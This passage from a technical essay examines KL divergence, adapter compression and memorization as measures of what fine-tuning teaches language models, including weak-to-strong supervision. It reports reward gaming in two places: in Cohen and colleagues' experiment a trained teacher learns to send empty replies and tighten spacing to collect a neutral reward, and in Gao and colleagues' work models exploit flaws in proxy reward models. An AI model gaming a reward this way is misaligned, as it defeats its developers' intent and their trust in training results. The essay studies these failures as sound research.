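*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had used as an exact value for years, is only an upper bound. The derivation treats u as continuous, but a model has a finite set of responses, each covering an interval of u. Merging the values within an interval can only reduce the divergence. The paper's counterexample is a fair coin where heads gets the higher reward. The best-of-n distribution is never more than 1 bit from the base, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the yes/no questions in the running example, best-of-16 is therefore within 1 bit of the base, well below the 2.65 bits the formula gives.

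For long text the formula is usually fine. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely response. With n = 16 and no response likelier than one in a million, the error is under 0.0005 nats. For short answers they offer estimates that use ε, the base probability of the chosen response. The simplest averages

log [ (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ]

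over many selections. It gives almost exactly 1 bit for 16 coin flips, but for long text it overshoots by up to (n − 1)/n nats. They also give a tighter estimate, though they could only conjecture, after tens of thousands of numerical trials, that its average never falls below the true KL.

If the reward is only pass or fail, best-of-n has a lower KL divergence from the base model than the formula gives, because samples with the same reward tie. With a base pass rate of 1/16, best-of-16 finds a passing answer 64% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1.67 bits.

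### Penalties and hard budgets

Most reinforcement learning on language models sets a price on KL instead of a limit. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL

and the best possible student gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y | x)·e^(r/β), where r is its reward. The same β can lead to very different amounts of KL. Suppose a developer picks β so that a task the base model passes 10% of the time ends up at 90%. With KL in nats this requires β of about 0.23. By Dymetman's formulas, the best student under that penalty does the following on easier and harder tasks:

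| Base model's pass rate | Student's pass rate | KL from the base, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.9 |

Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate first and calculating β from it, which requires only an estimate of the base model's pass rate.

A hard budget limits the KL itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, first tried and failed to tune a per-token KL penalty. Whenever their model found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the model from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that takes the KL budget as an input and can't exceed it. Using KL as an information limit requires such a guarantee, or at least a measurement of the KL after training, because the penalty coefficient β alone doesn't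 determine the KL.

When rewards are pass or fail, a weak penalty may also fail to stop the student from collapsing to a single correct answer. Without any penalty, a student that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers. With a small penalty, the filtered model should score highest, since it is the closest to the base among students that are always correct. Dymetman argues that training may not reach it, because a language model can easily memorize one correct answer but may be unable to represent the filtered model.

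He demonstrates this on three-token sequences, which pass if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The student could see only the previous token when choosing the next, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. This is a toy example, and he presents the argument as a prediction about language models, not a proof. He also reports that a student able to represent the filtered model still collapsed under weak penalties, so the student's limits can't be the whole explanation.

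Collapse increases KL without adding information from the reward. Suppose the reward accepts eight answers, and the base model gives each a probability of 1/128, for a total of 1/16. A student that always gives the same accepted answer has a KL divergence of 7 bits from the base model. The reward accounts for 4 of those bits. If chance decided which accepted answer the student settled on, the other 3 bits contain no information about the reward.

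### Short rules with large KL, rare changes with small KL

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a student to begin every response with the same sentence, which the base model would have written with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The sentence adds 40 bits to the KL of every response, or 400,000 bits over 10,000 responses. But 40 bits are enough to specify the sentence once, plus a few more for the instruction to always use it. By total KL, this student would seem to have learned far more than the one in the running example, whose total was 2,600 bits over the same number of questions.

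Average KL can also be very small when training has greatly changed the response to a rare prompt. This failure is more worrying, and EDL shares it. Suppose training changes only the response to one prompt in 10,000, by 30 bits, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion response almost certain. The average KL is 0.003 bits per prompt. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss the affected prompt about 90% of the time, so the measured value would usually be zero. Reporting the largest KL on any prompt as well as the average is an easy improvement, but it only helps if the sample contains the affected prompt. Cohen and colleagues define their theoretical budget by the worst case over everything the model might observe, which includes rare prompts, but an experimenter can't measure that worst case by sampling.

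Their experiment shows how much a modest KL budget can change a model's behaviour. A model built on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher in a conversation, and the original Mixtral played the pupil. A third model rated the positivity of the pupil's replies from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of either 10 nats (14.4 bits) or 20 nats (28.9 bits).

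With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The pupil then did the same, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on this strategy but couldn't reliably keep the conversation empty. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

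Almost all of the KL from the teacher's silence accrued at the start of the conversation. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so each further empty turn added almost no KL. Within one conversation, KL behaves rather like the length of a description of the new rule. This doesn't hold across separate conversations, because the base model starts each one without the pattern in its context and the KL accrues again.

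This is also why KL per token was misleading here. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total KL budget fixed, KL per token fell. Empty replies, however, stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The researchers advise developers to monitor total KL.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that more pretraining data wouldn't help much. An ideal predictor of human behaviour gives some probability to simple behaviours in situations it has never seen, even behaviours no human would choose, because it can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability with a KL of roughly the length of a short program. A small KL from a model that imitates people therefore doesn't imply a small KL from the people. The experiment is at best suggestive support for this, since it has six usable runs on a single odd reward,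 and nobody could build the theorem's ideal predictor. Regardless, a budget of 10 nats allows the model to do reliably what the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations.

### How much reward a budget buys

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a model spends its KL. They let a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the large "gold" model first rose and then fell as the language model began to exploit the errors of its small reward model. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed

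best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare different methods, because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, changing how far the model moved but not its gold score at a given KL. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

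The general shape of the curve has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score, and found half the error of a quadratic in KL. The position of the peak is less dependable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-weight model overoptimized severely at KL values where 1-billion and 6.9-billion-weight models did not immediately collapse. So a KL that was safe for one model is weak evidence of what is safe for another, even in the same family.

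Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the square root. They assume that the true rewards of the possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL in nats, averaged over possible datasets, then for any t > 0

gain in true reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t gives an upper limit of σ√(2K) on the gain. Doubling this limit takes four times the KL, and 10 nats allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations.

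The amount of data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the student can't do better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If a share p of all responses suits any given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The useful KL budget therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, by about 1 bit each time the data doubles.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation and fitted clearly better than M or √M. It was barely distinguishable from log M, which fitted the smallest reward model about as well (0.990 against 0.992), though statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger ones. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but didn't train a policy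 or use human preferences.

Their theory explains why the curve rises and levels off, but not why it falls. The reward model in their proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimizing against it never lowers the true reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from reward models that are worse estimates.

### KL and forgetting

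KL from the base may also indicate how much of its earlier ability a model loses in training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised training on written answers or reinforcement learning (GRPO) with no KL penalty. When the models performed similarly on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated benchmarks.

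Of the quantities tested as predictors of forgetting across training methods, KL divergence measured on the new task was the best. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved, and 71% in the language models. The 96% and 71% figures use D(base‖student), whereas the information budget uses D(student‖base), which explained 93% in the image experiment.

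Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting by intervening on it. In their image experiment, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally valid. They worked out which valid labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and trained it on those. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, which suggests that the target matters more than the training method.

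According to their theory, reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards ends at the passing policy closest to the base model in KL divergence. The theory assumes that the average of any two policies the model can represent is also one it can represent, and Dymetman's argument about collapse is a reason to doubt the result for language models. The experiments support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model than training on answers from another source.

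Other evidence for the link between KL and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO produced smaller KL and less forgetting, but the correlation between the two across all its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Noise may have lowered the correlation, since the paper estimated each KL from 100 examples. Even so, KL on the new task looks useful as a warning sign but not as a replacement for testing the old abilities directly.

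## Compressing the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights

KL divergence compares the behavior of the student and the base model, but an experimenter can also compare their weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the student's gives the changes training made, which are all that someone with the base model needs to rebuild the student.

As with the two-part code, sending the whole list of weight changes takes far more bits than sending the labels. Training only a few numbers gives a shorter description, and so does training normally and compressing the difference afterwards. Both give an upper bound on the description length of the change, because a better method might find a shorter file. Another approach is to measure how many bits of training data the changed weights store. If the data are random and exceed what the weights can hold, this measures the weights' capacity,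 which is the most they could store, rather than how much a real training signal put there.

For a training signal T and trained weights W, averaging over possible signals,

memorized bits ≤ I(T; W) ≤ H(W) ≤ file size

Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent training examples, the sum of the bits memorized from each example can't exceed the information W contains about the whole dataset, which in turn can't exceed the entropy of W. If the experimenter chooses the file format before training, the compressed file can't be smaller on average than that entropy. A small file therefore rules out a large transfer of information, whatever the signal was, but a large file is compatible with either a small or a large transfer.

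Someone with the base model, the questions and the training recipe can rebuild the example's student from 7,750 bits of labels, so compressing the weight change helps them only if the result is shorter than 7,750 bits. However, a receiver of the compressed weight change doesn't need the questions or the recipe, and the method works equally well for a student trained on rewards.

### LoRA adapters

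Most attempts to make the change small start from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the base model multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and uses

W = W₀ + (a/r)·B·A

instead, where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and a is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B, which together are called the adapter. B starts at zero, so the student initially behaves exactly like the base model.

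The adapter has r(d_in + d_out) numbers per matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full change has a million numbers and an adapter with r = 1 has 2,000. The adapter has fewer numbers because it can only represent some changes. With r = 1, for example, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row.

The table compares adapters of two sizes with the full change and with the labels:

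| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Full change to half a billion weights, 16 bits each | 8 billion |
| Adapter with 550,000 weights, 16 bits each | 8.8 million |
| Adapter with 500 weights, 16 bits each | 8,000 |
| The weak labels, sent one at a time | 7,750 |

Setting r = 1 on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, gives the 550,000-weight adapter. An adapter with 500 weights requires a different construction.

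### Training very few parameters

The idea that fine-tuning needs few dimensions is older than LoRA. In 2018 Li and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of training problems, roughly the smallest number of coordinates in which training can still find a good solution. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied intrinsic dimension to language models in 2020 and argued that a low value explains why fine-tuning them works so well.

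*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned copy. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. This gap is measured from the base model before fine-tuning, so the share recovered isn't the PGR of a weak-to-strong experiment. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share recovered across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

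At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000. These figures assume that a shared random seed picks the parameters, so the receiver knows which ones changed. If the experimenter had searched for the best 100 among 8 billion weights, identifying them would take about 2,800 bits, more than the 1,600 bits for their values.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix to

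W = W₀ + U·Σ·(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)·Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W₀, which identifies the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many layers can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter. The receiver can compute U, Σ and V from the base model and regenerate the P matrices from a seed, so only the v's need to be sent.

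Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematics word problems, brought a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to 91% accuracy by training 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits (26 bytes) at 16 bits each. Training 120 parameters brought it to 95%. Training on written answers reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The rewards in this experiment could have supplied far more information than the trained parameters could store. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Each attempt's reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits. The trained parameters can hold at most 208 bits, about 0.2% of that.

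The size of the improvement is less clear. The paper's text lists the model's accuracy before fine-tuning as 76%, but one of its tables, which takes its baselines from earlier work, lists 88.2%. If the higher figure is right, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gained about 3 points, and training on written answers made the model worse. Results on six mathematics benchmarks are more convincing, though they rely on the same earlier work for comparison. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

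I doubt that 208 bits could contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. I think such a small bound is the clearest kind of evidence for elicitation that any of the measures provides, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the student learned. The Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, which could be why Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters. If so, the result would be a less impressive demonstration of reasoning but still an example of elicitation.

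If a student fails to learn a task with 13 parameters, that is much weaker evidence than a success would be. The task may need more than 208 bits, or the 13 directions in which training could move the weights may have missed a change that is easy to describe. Results at this scale also depend on how the parameters are shared and stored. In the TinyLoRA experiments, sharing parameters between layers of similar depth worked better than sharing them between layers of the same type, and 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit numbers even in files of equal size.

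### Compressing the difference after training

Quantization shortens a file by rounding each number to one of a few levels and storing only which level it is. This alone can't compress the change to an ordinary model enough, because even at 1 bit per weight, the change to half a billion weights would take half a billion bits. The compression therefore has to start from a small set of numbers.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combined quantization with TinyLoRA. They worked with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on tasks where a program can check the answers. Their procedure has three steps:

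1. Reinforcement learning trains an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64. This model becomes the teacher.
2. A fresh copy of the base model with a TinyLoRA adapter learns to imitate the teacher. It writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token.
3. Quantization rounds the adapter's numbers to five levels.

The TinyLoRA adapter has 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 numbers. Each number takes one of five levels, so a plain code needs 3 bits per number, or 11,952 bits in total. Zhu and colleagues instead used an adaptive code, which predicts each level from how often it has come up so far. This is prequential coding again, applied to weights instead of labels. Specifying the five levels takes another 80 bits, and specifying how many levels there are takes 4 bits, because they tried ten different numbers of levels.

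| Task | Average bits per number | Whole file, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.83 | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 0.91 | 3,710 |
| Mathematics | 1.91 | 7,726 |
| Database queries | 1.98 | 7,987 |

Every file is smaller than a kilobyte. The programming and general-knowledge files are the smallest because over 80% of their numbers rounded to a single level near zero. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary by the investment firm that sponsored the work, reports that the adapters stopped working with only two levels (1 bit per number), and that at high precision the file size grew faster than the accuracy.

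These sizes describe the students, not what reinforcement learning did to the teachers. The students were new models that kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy and were, on average, 14,796 times more compressible. So 7,726 bits are enough to specify a model that does nearly as well at mathematics as its teacher. The teacher's weights may contain far more information, including details of its training problems that the student never learned.

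The second step also bears on why training on written answers did so badly with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that written answers make a model absorb many irrelevant bits, leaving no room in a tiny adapter. But feedback on every token also supplies many bits, and on mathematics it gave Zhu and colleagues rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did in the same adapter. The difference is probably that their student model wrote the text itself, so it didn't have to imitate anyone else's wording. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised results might change if the model trained on its own outputs. The comparison isn't exact, since Zhu and colleagues' adapter had 3,984 parameters, about 300 times as many.

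### What a short file guarantees

Zhu and colleagues wanted short files because a model with a short description can't have overfitted its training data by much. This argument is a concrete case of the PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier.

Suppose a model passes on a share R̂ of m randomly chosen training prompts, and its true pass rate is R. For a model fixed before anyone saw the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality says that R̂ exceeds R by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2mt²). But training picks a model *because* it does well on those prompts, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might have picked. Zhu and colleagues share out a total failure probability δ among all possible models, giving a model with a C-bit file a share of about δ·2^(−C). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

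R ≥ R̂ − √[ (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

The full theorem has small extra terms, one for marking where the file ends and others for the randomness in the model's answers. In the proof, the random draws are a separate input that doesn't depend on the weights, so the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the draws and the weights.

In PAC-Bayes terms, the prior is P(W) = 2^(−C). If training ends at one exact setting of quantized weights, the KL divergence from this prior is C bits. Without quantization, the divergence would be infinite for exact weights in a continuous range.

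For mathematics there were 456,285 problems and the file had 7,726 bits. With δ at 5%, the formula gives

√[ (7,726 × 0.693 + 3) / 912,570 ] = 0.077

or 7.7 percentage points. Estimating the pass rate from 64 answers per problem costs about 1 point more, and scoring only 4,096 of the problems costs about 2. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 11 points below the measured one. Over the four tasks, the guarantees were 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. With an ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model, the file was so long that the guarantee was worthless.

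The running example has far too few labels for this. With an 8,000-bit file and 10,000 labels, the penalty is 53 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require a file of at most 68 bits, enough for four 16-bit parameters.

Fresh labels are the better choice for someone who only wants to know how well a student does on new questions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the formula doesn't include the file size when the test data played no part in choosing the model. In the example, 10,000 fresh labels would reduce the penalty to 1.2 points without any compression. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why the model generalizes, or when training has used every available label. Either guarantee applies to whatever score the checker gives, so if the checker compares answers with weak labels, the guarantee covers agreement with the supervisor.

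### Measuring how much an adapter can store

A file's size is an upper bound on the information stored in it. Measuring that information directly requires a reference model that hasn't seen the training examples, and no exact one is available for ordinary text. In their memorization study, Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by training on random tokens. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from V possibilities, encoding a string of T tokens with any model that hasn't seen it takes at least T log₂ V bits on average. One string doesn't help predict another, so every bit saved relative to that minimum is due to memorization.

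They trained models on larger and larger random datasets. The total number of memorized bits grew with the dataset until it levelled off at the model's capacity. For small GPT-style models, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the bits used to store each weight thus increased capacity by only 9%. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found a capacity of 2 bits per weight for facts, even after quantizing the weights to 8 bits.

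Tan and colleagues applied the same method to adapters. Each of their strings had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A string that takes 500 bits to encode after training counts as 204 memorized bits, and one that takes more than 704 counts as zero. On a frozen model with 2.2 million weights, the longest training runs gave these capacities:

| What they trained | Number of weights | Bits stored per weight |
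|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. An adapter on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much information as an adapter of about the same size on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapter for that model was very sensitive to the learning rate. This may be because an MLP adapter changes the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter can change it only through averages over earlier positions. The number of trainable weights alone is therefore a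 poor guide to how much an adapter can store.

As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random strings that the adapters hadn't trained on. The adapters saved less than 0.25 bits per string on these, so the stored bits came from the training strings.

The capacities are probably underestimates. Readings after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% below those after 256,000, which were still rising slowly. The method also ignores partial learning. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits to encode a random string, because it assigns higher probability to real text. An adapter has to remove 364 of those bits, bringing the string down to 704, before anything counts as memorized. With 3,200 strings, an adapter on this model stored over a million bits. With 6,400 strings the reading was zero, presumably because the adapter had learned too little about each string to get any of them below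 704 bits.

An adapter can have a high capacity for random data even when the base model knows nothing useful. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights, it at first stored only 0.71 bits per weight, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained network, because the random network's output layer was scaled so low that no token could get a probability above about 2%. After they added one trainable number to rescale the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. This capacity therefore can't help to tell elicitation from teaching.

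Capacity doesn't help with the running example either. The adapter with 550,000 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per weight, or 1.2 million bits in total, which is more than 150 times the 7,750 bits of the weak labels. Such an adapter could memorize every label using less than 1% of its capacity, so its capacity doesn't show how much the student took in. At the same rate, only an adapter with fewer than about 4,500 weights would be too small to store all 10,000 labels.

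### What ordinary fine-tuning stores

To see how much of this capacity a real task uses, Tan and colleagues compared the bits an adapter saves on its training answers with the bits it saves on the same number of unseen answers:

G = (bits saved on training answers) − (bits saved on unseen answers)

Both savings are relative to the base model. Learning the task shortens both codes, so what remains should be specific to the training examples.

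In the running example, G is the same 1,400 bits that made the final training loss a misleading reference for absorbed information.

The example also gives a lower bound on the size of the weight change. If the supervisor's errors were random, a predictor built without access to the training labels would need at least 7,219 bits on average to encode them. The trained student needs only 6,000, so its weights must contain at least about 1,219 bits about those particular labels. The example's figures imply that some of the errors are predictable, which would lower this bound. An adapter with 20 parameters of 16 bits each holds only 320 bits, so it couldn't memorize 1,219. Training a very small adapter is therefore a simple way to limit memorization.

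Tan and colleagues measured G on three-digit addition, using 2,000 training problems and a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights. Training on written answers raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%, and GRPO raised it to 94%. To allow for chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of problems, they also trained control adapters on other additions:

| Training | G, in bits | G for the controls | Difference |
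|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 215 ± 19 | 22 ± 36 | 193 |
| GRPO | 113 ± 4 | 55 ± 15 | about 57 |

This is where the threefold difference between the two methods comes from. With three runs per method and such variable controls, the true ratio could easily be two or five. Both amounts are tiny compared with the 4.4 million bits the adapter could hold at 2 bits per weight; 193 bits is less than 0.005% of that.

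GRPO stored some information in the weights here because the base model already gets most additions right, so it repeatedly samples the correct answer and is rewarded for it. Although the reward is a single bit, the model learns from every token of the rewarded answer.

The model had no way to work out the planted secrets, however. Besides the two-digit secrets, Tan and colleagues planted eight-digit ones, which contain 26.4 bits each. Training on written answers stored 4.5 of these bits if the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 if it appeared 4 times and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times.

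GRPO scored zero on the secrets partly because the measure counts memorization only when a secret's codelength drops below that of a uniform guess, which is 6.6 bits for a two-digit secret. For each of the most frequent two-digit secrets, GRPO drew 1,536 answers, of which at most 10 matched. The average codelength of these secrets fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, so none of the fall counted. The codelength fell more for secrets with more matches, by up to 0.48 bits. With more matches, GRPO would probably have begun to store the secrets too.

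### Thresholds in bits per parameter

Donoway and colleagues divide EDL, their measure of absorbed information, by the number of trainable parameters. They report that small adapters do clearly worse than full fine-tuning once this ratio passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. *Bits That Count* bases its predictions about small adapters on limits of this kind.

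Limited storage could explain the teaching threshold, which isn't far below the 2 to 3.4 bits per weight that adapters can store. It can't explain the elicitation threshold, because an adapter at 0.01 bits per parameter has used less than 1% of its capacity. Donoway and colleagues attribute the difference between the thresholds to the different amounts of information the two kinds of learning require, but they leave the thresholds' theoretical basis and exact values as open questions.

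Part of the difference could come from dividing EDL by the number of parameters. Suppose that on two tasks, adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when they have fewer than 1,000 parameters. If EDL is 50 bits on one task and 5,000 on the other, the thresholds are 0.05 and 5 bits per parameter, even though both tasks need the same adapter size. Elicitation has a low EDL by definition, so a low threshold may only reflect that. Plotting performance against adapter size for matched pairs of tasks would show whether the adapter size they need also differs.

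In the running example, EDL is 350 bits. An adapter with 500 parameters would have 0.7 bits per parameter, which is too many for elicitation but acceptable for teaching. The student would need between 3,500 and 35,000 parameters under the elicitation threshold, and no more than 350 under the teaching threshold. It seems odd that bringing out an existing ability should need a larger adapter than teaching a new one with the same EDL. Still, the elicitation range roughly agrees with *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, where thousands to tens of thousands of random parameters recovered 95% of the gap.

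An experimenter needs to know whether the task is elicitation or teaching before choosing the right threshold. Training adapters of several sizes and finding where performance drops would give some evidence, but the result has the same weaknesses as EDL. Wider blocks, for instance, would raise both EDL and the bits per parameter by the same factor without changing the final student. Donoway and colleagues also analyze only supervised fine-tuning, so the thresholds don't explain why 13 parameters were enough for reinforcement learning.

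## Telling knowledge of the truth from imitation of the supervisor's errors

A weak model's mistakes usually follow patterns. For example, it may misread negations or answer yes too often when a question is long. A student trained on its labels can learn these patterns along with the task. Any measure scored on fresh weak labels then counts the patterns as useful information, because they help the student predict those labels. In the running example, the student's loss on weak labels showed earlier that some of its 350 absorbed bits must describe the supervisor's mistakes, but measuring how many requires gold labels.

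### How much students copy

A student copies more of its supervisor's errors when it can predict them easily. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce. The student ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it averaged out the random errors but apparently kept the systematic ones.

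In a more extreme test, they wrote the weak label into every prompt as somebody's opinion, so that the student could copy it without knowing anything about the task. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

Ordinary students also copy errors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats the supervisor's errors more often than it makes new ones. The confidence term lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student then agreed with the gold labels more often than with the weak labels it was trained on.

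Copying also increases during training, so gold accuracy can peak partway through. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to gold labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping at the best point according to weak labels. Stopping when the weak validation loss reaches its minimum therefore protects EDL from overconfidence but doesn't prevent imitation.

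Yao and colleagues saw the same thing in 2025 with open models that learned to recognize harmless chatbot replies. The accuracy of GPT-2 and Pythia students fell towards the supervisor's with more passes over the training data. The largest GPT-2 student even fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model.

Larger students copied fewer errors in the OpenAI experiments, whether Burns and colleagues measured copying by agreement or by cross-entropy. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human supervisors. The students had no special preparation for imitating small language models, whereas a model pretrained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people say, including their mistakes.

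### Encoding gold labels

The simplest remedy is to compute information transfer (L_IT) with gold labels as the separate dataset. L_IT then measures how many bits of gold labelling the weak supervision saved. Learning the supervisor's errors no longer increases L_IT, because the gold labels don't contain them.

To add some numbers to the running example, suppose that the student always states 79% confidence. This gives the familiar 0.74 bits per weak label if it agrees with 79% of them. It is right on 88% of questions, so a gold label takes an average of

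0.88 × 0.340 + 0.12 × 2.252 = 0.57 bits

With 1,000 gold labels in two blocks, and invented figures for the second block, the measurement might look like this:

| Gold labels | Bits per label from the base model | Bits per label from the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Total bits | 640 | 489 |

L_IT on gold labels is 151 bits. The table also shows that after 100 gold labels, the base model needs 0.60 bits for the next one, while the student needs 0.57 before seeing any. The student's 10,000 weak labels were therefore worth slightly more than 100 gold labels.

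A student can have a positive value without surpassing its supervisor. A perfect imitator with 80% confidence would need 0.72 bits per gold label, 0.28 fewer than the base model. It is fairer to compare the student's loss on gold labels with the supervisor's own, after adjusting the supervisor's confidence. The supervisor's adjusted loss is 0.72 bits if it is equally reliable on every question.

L_IT can also be negative. Overconfidence can cause this, as before, and so can damage to an ability the base model already had. On chess puzzles, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR can't reveal this because it measures improvement over the supervisor's performance, not the base model's.

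A small L_IT does not always mean that the weak supervision failed. If the base model can learn the task from ten gold labels, weak supervision can save hardly any gold labelling. The base model's codelength curve shows whether this is the case.

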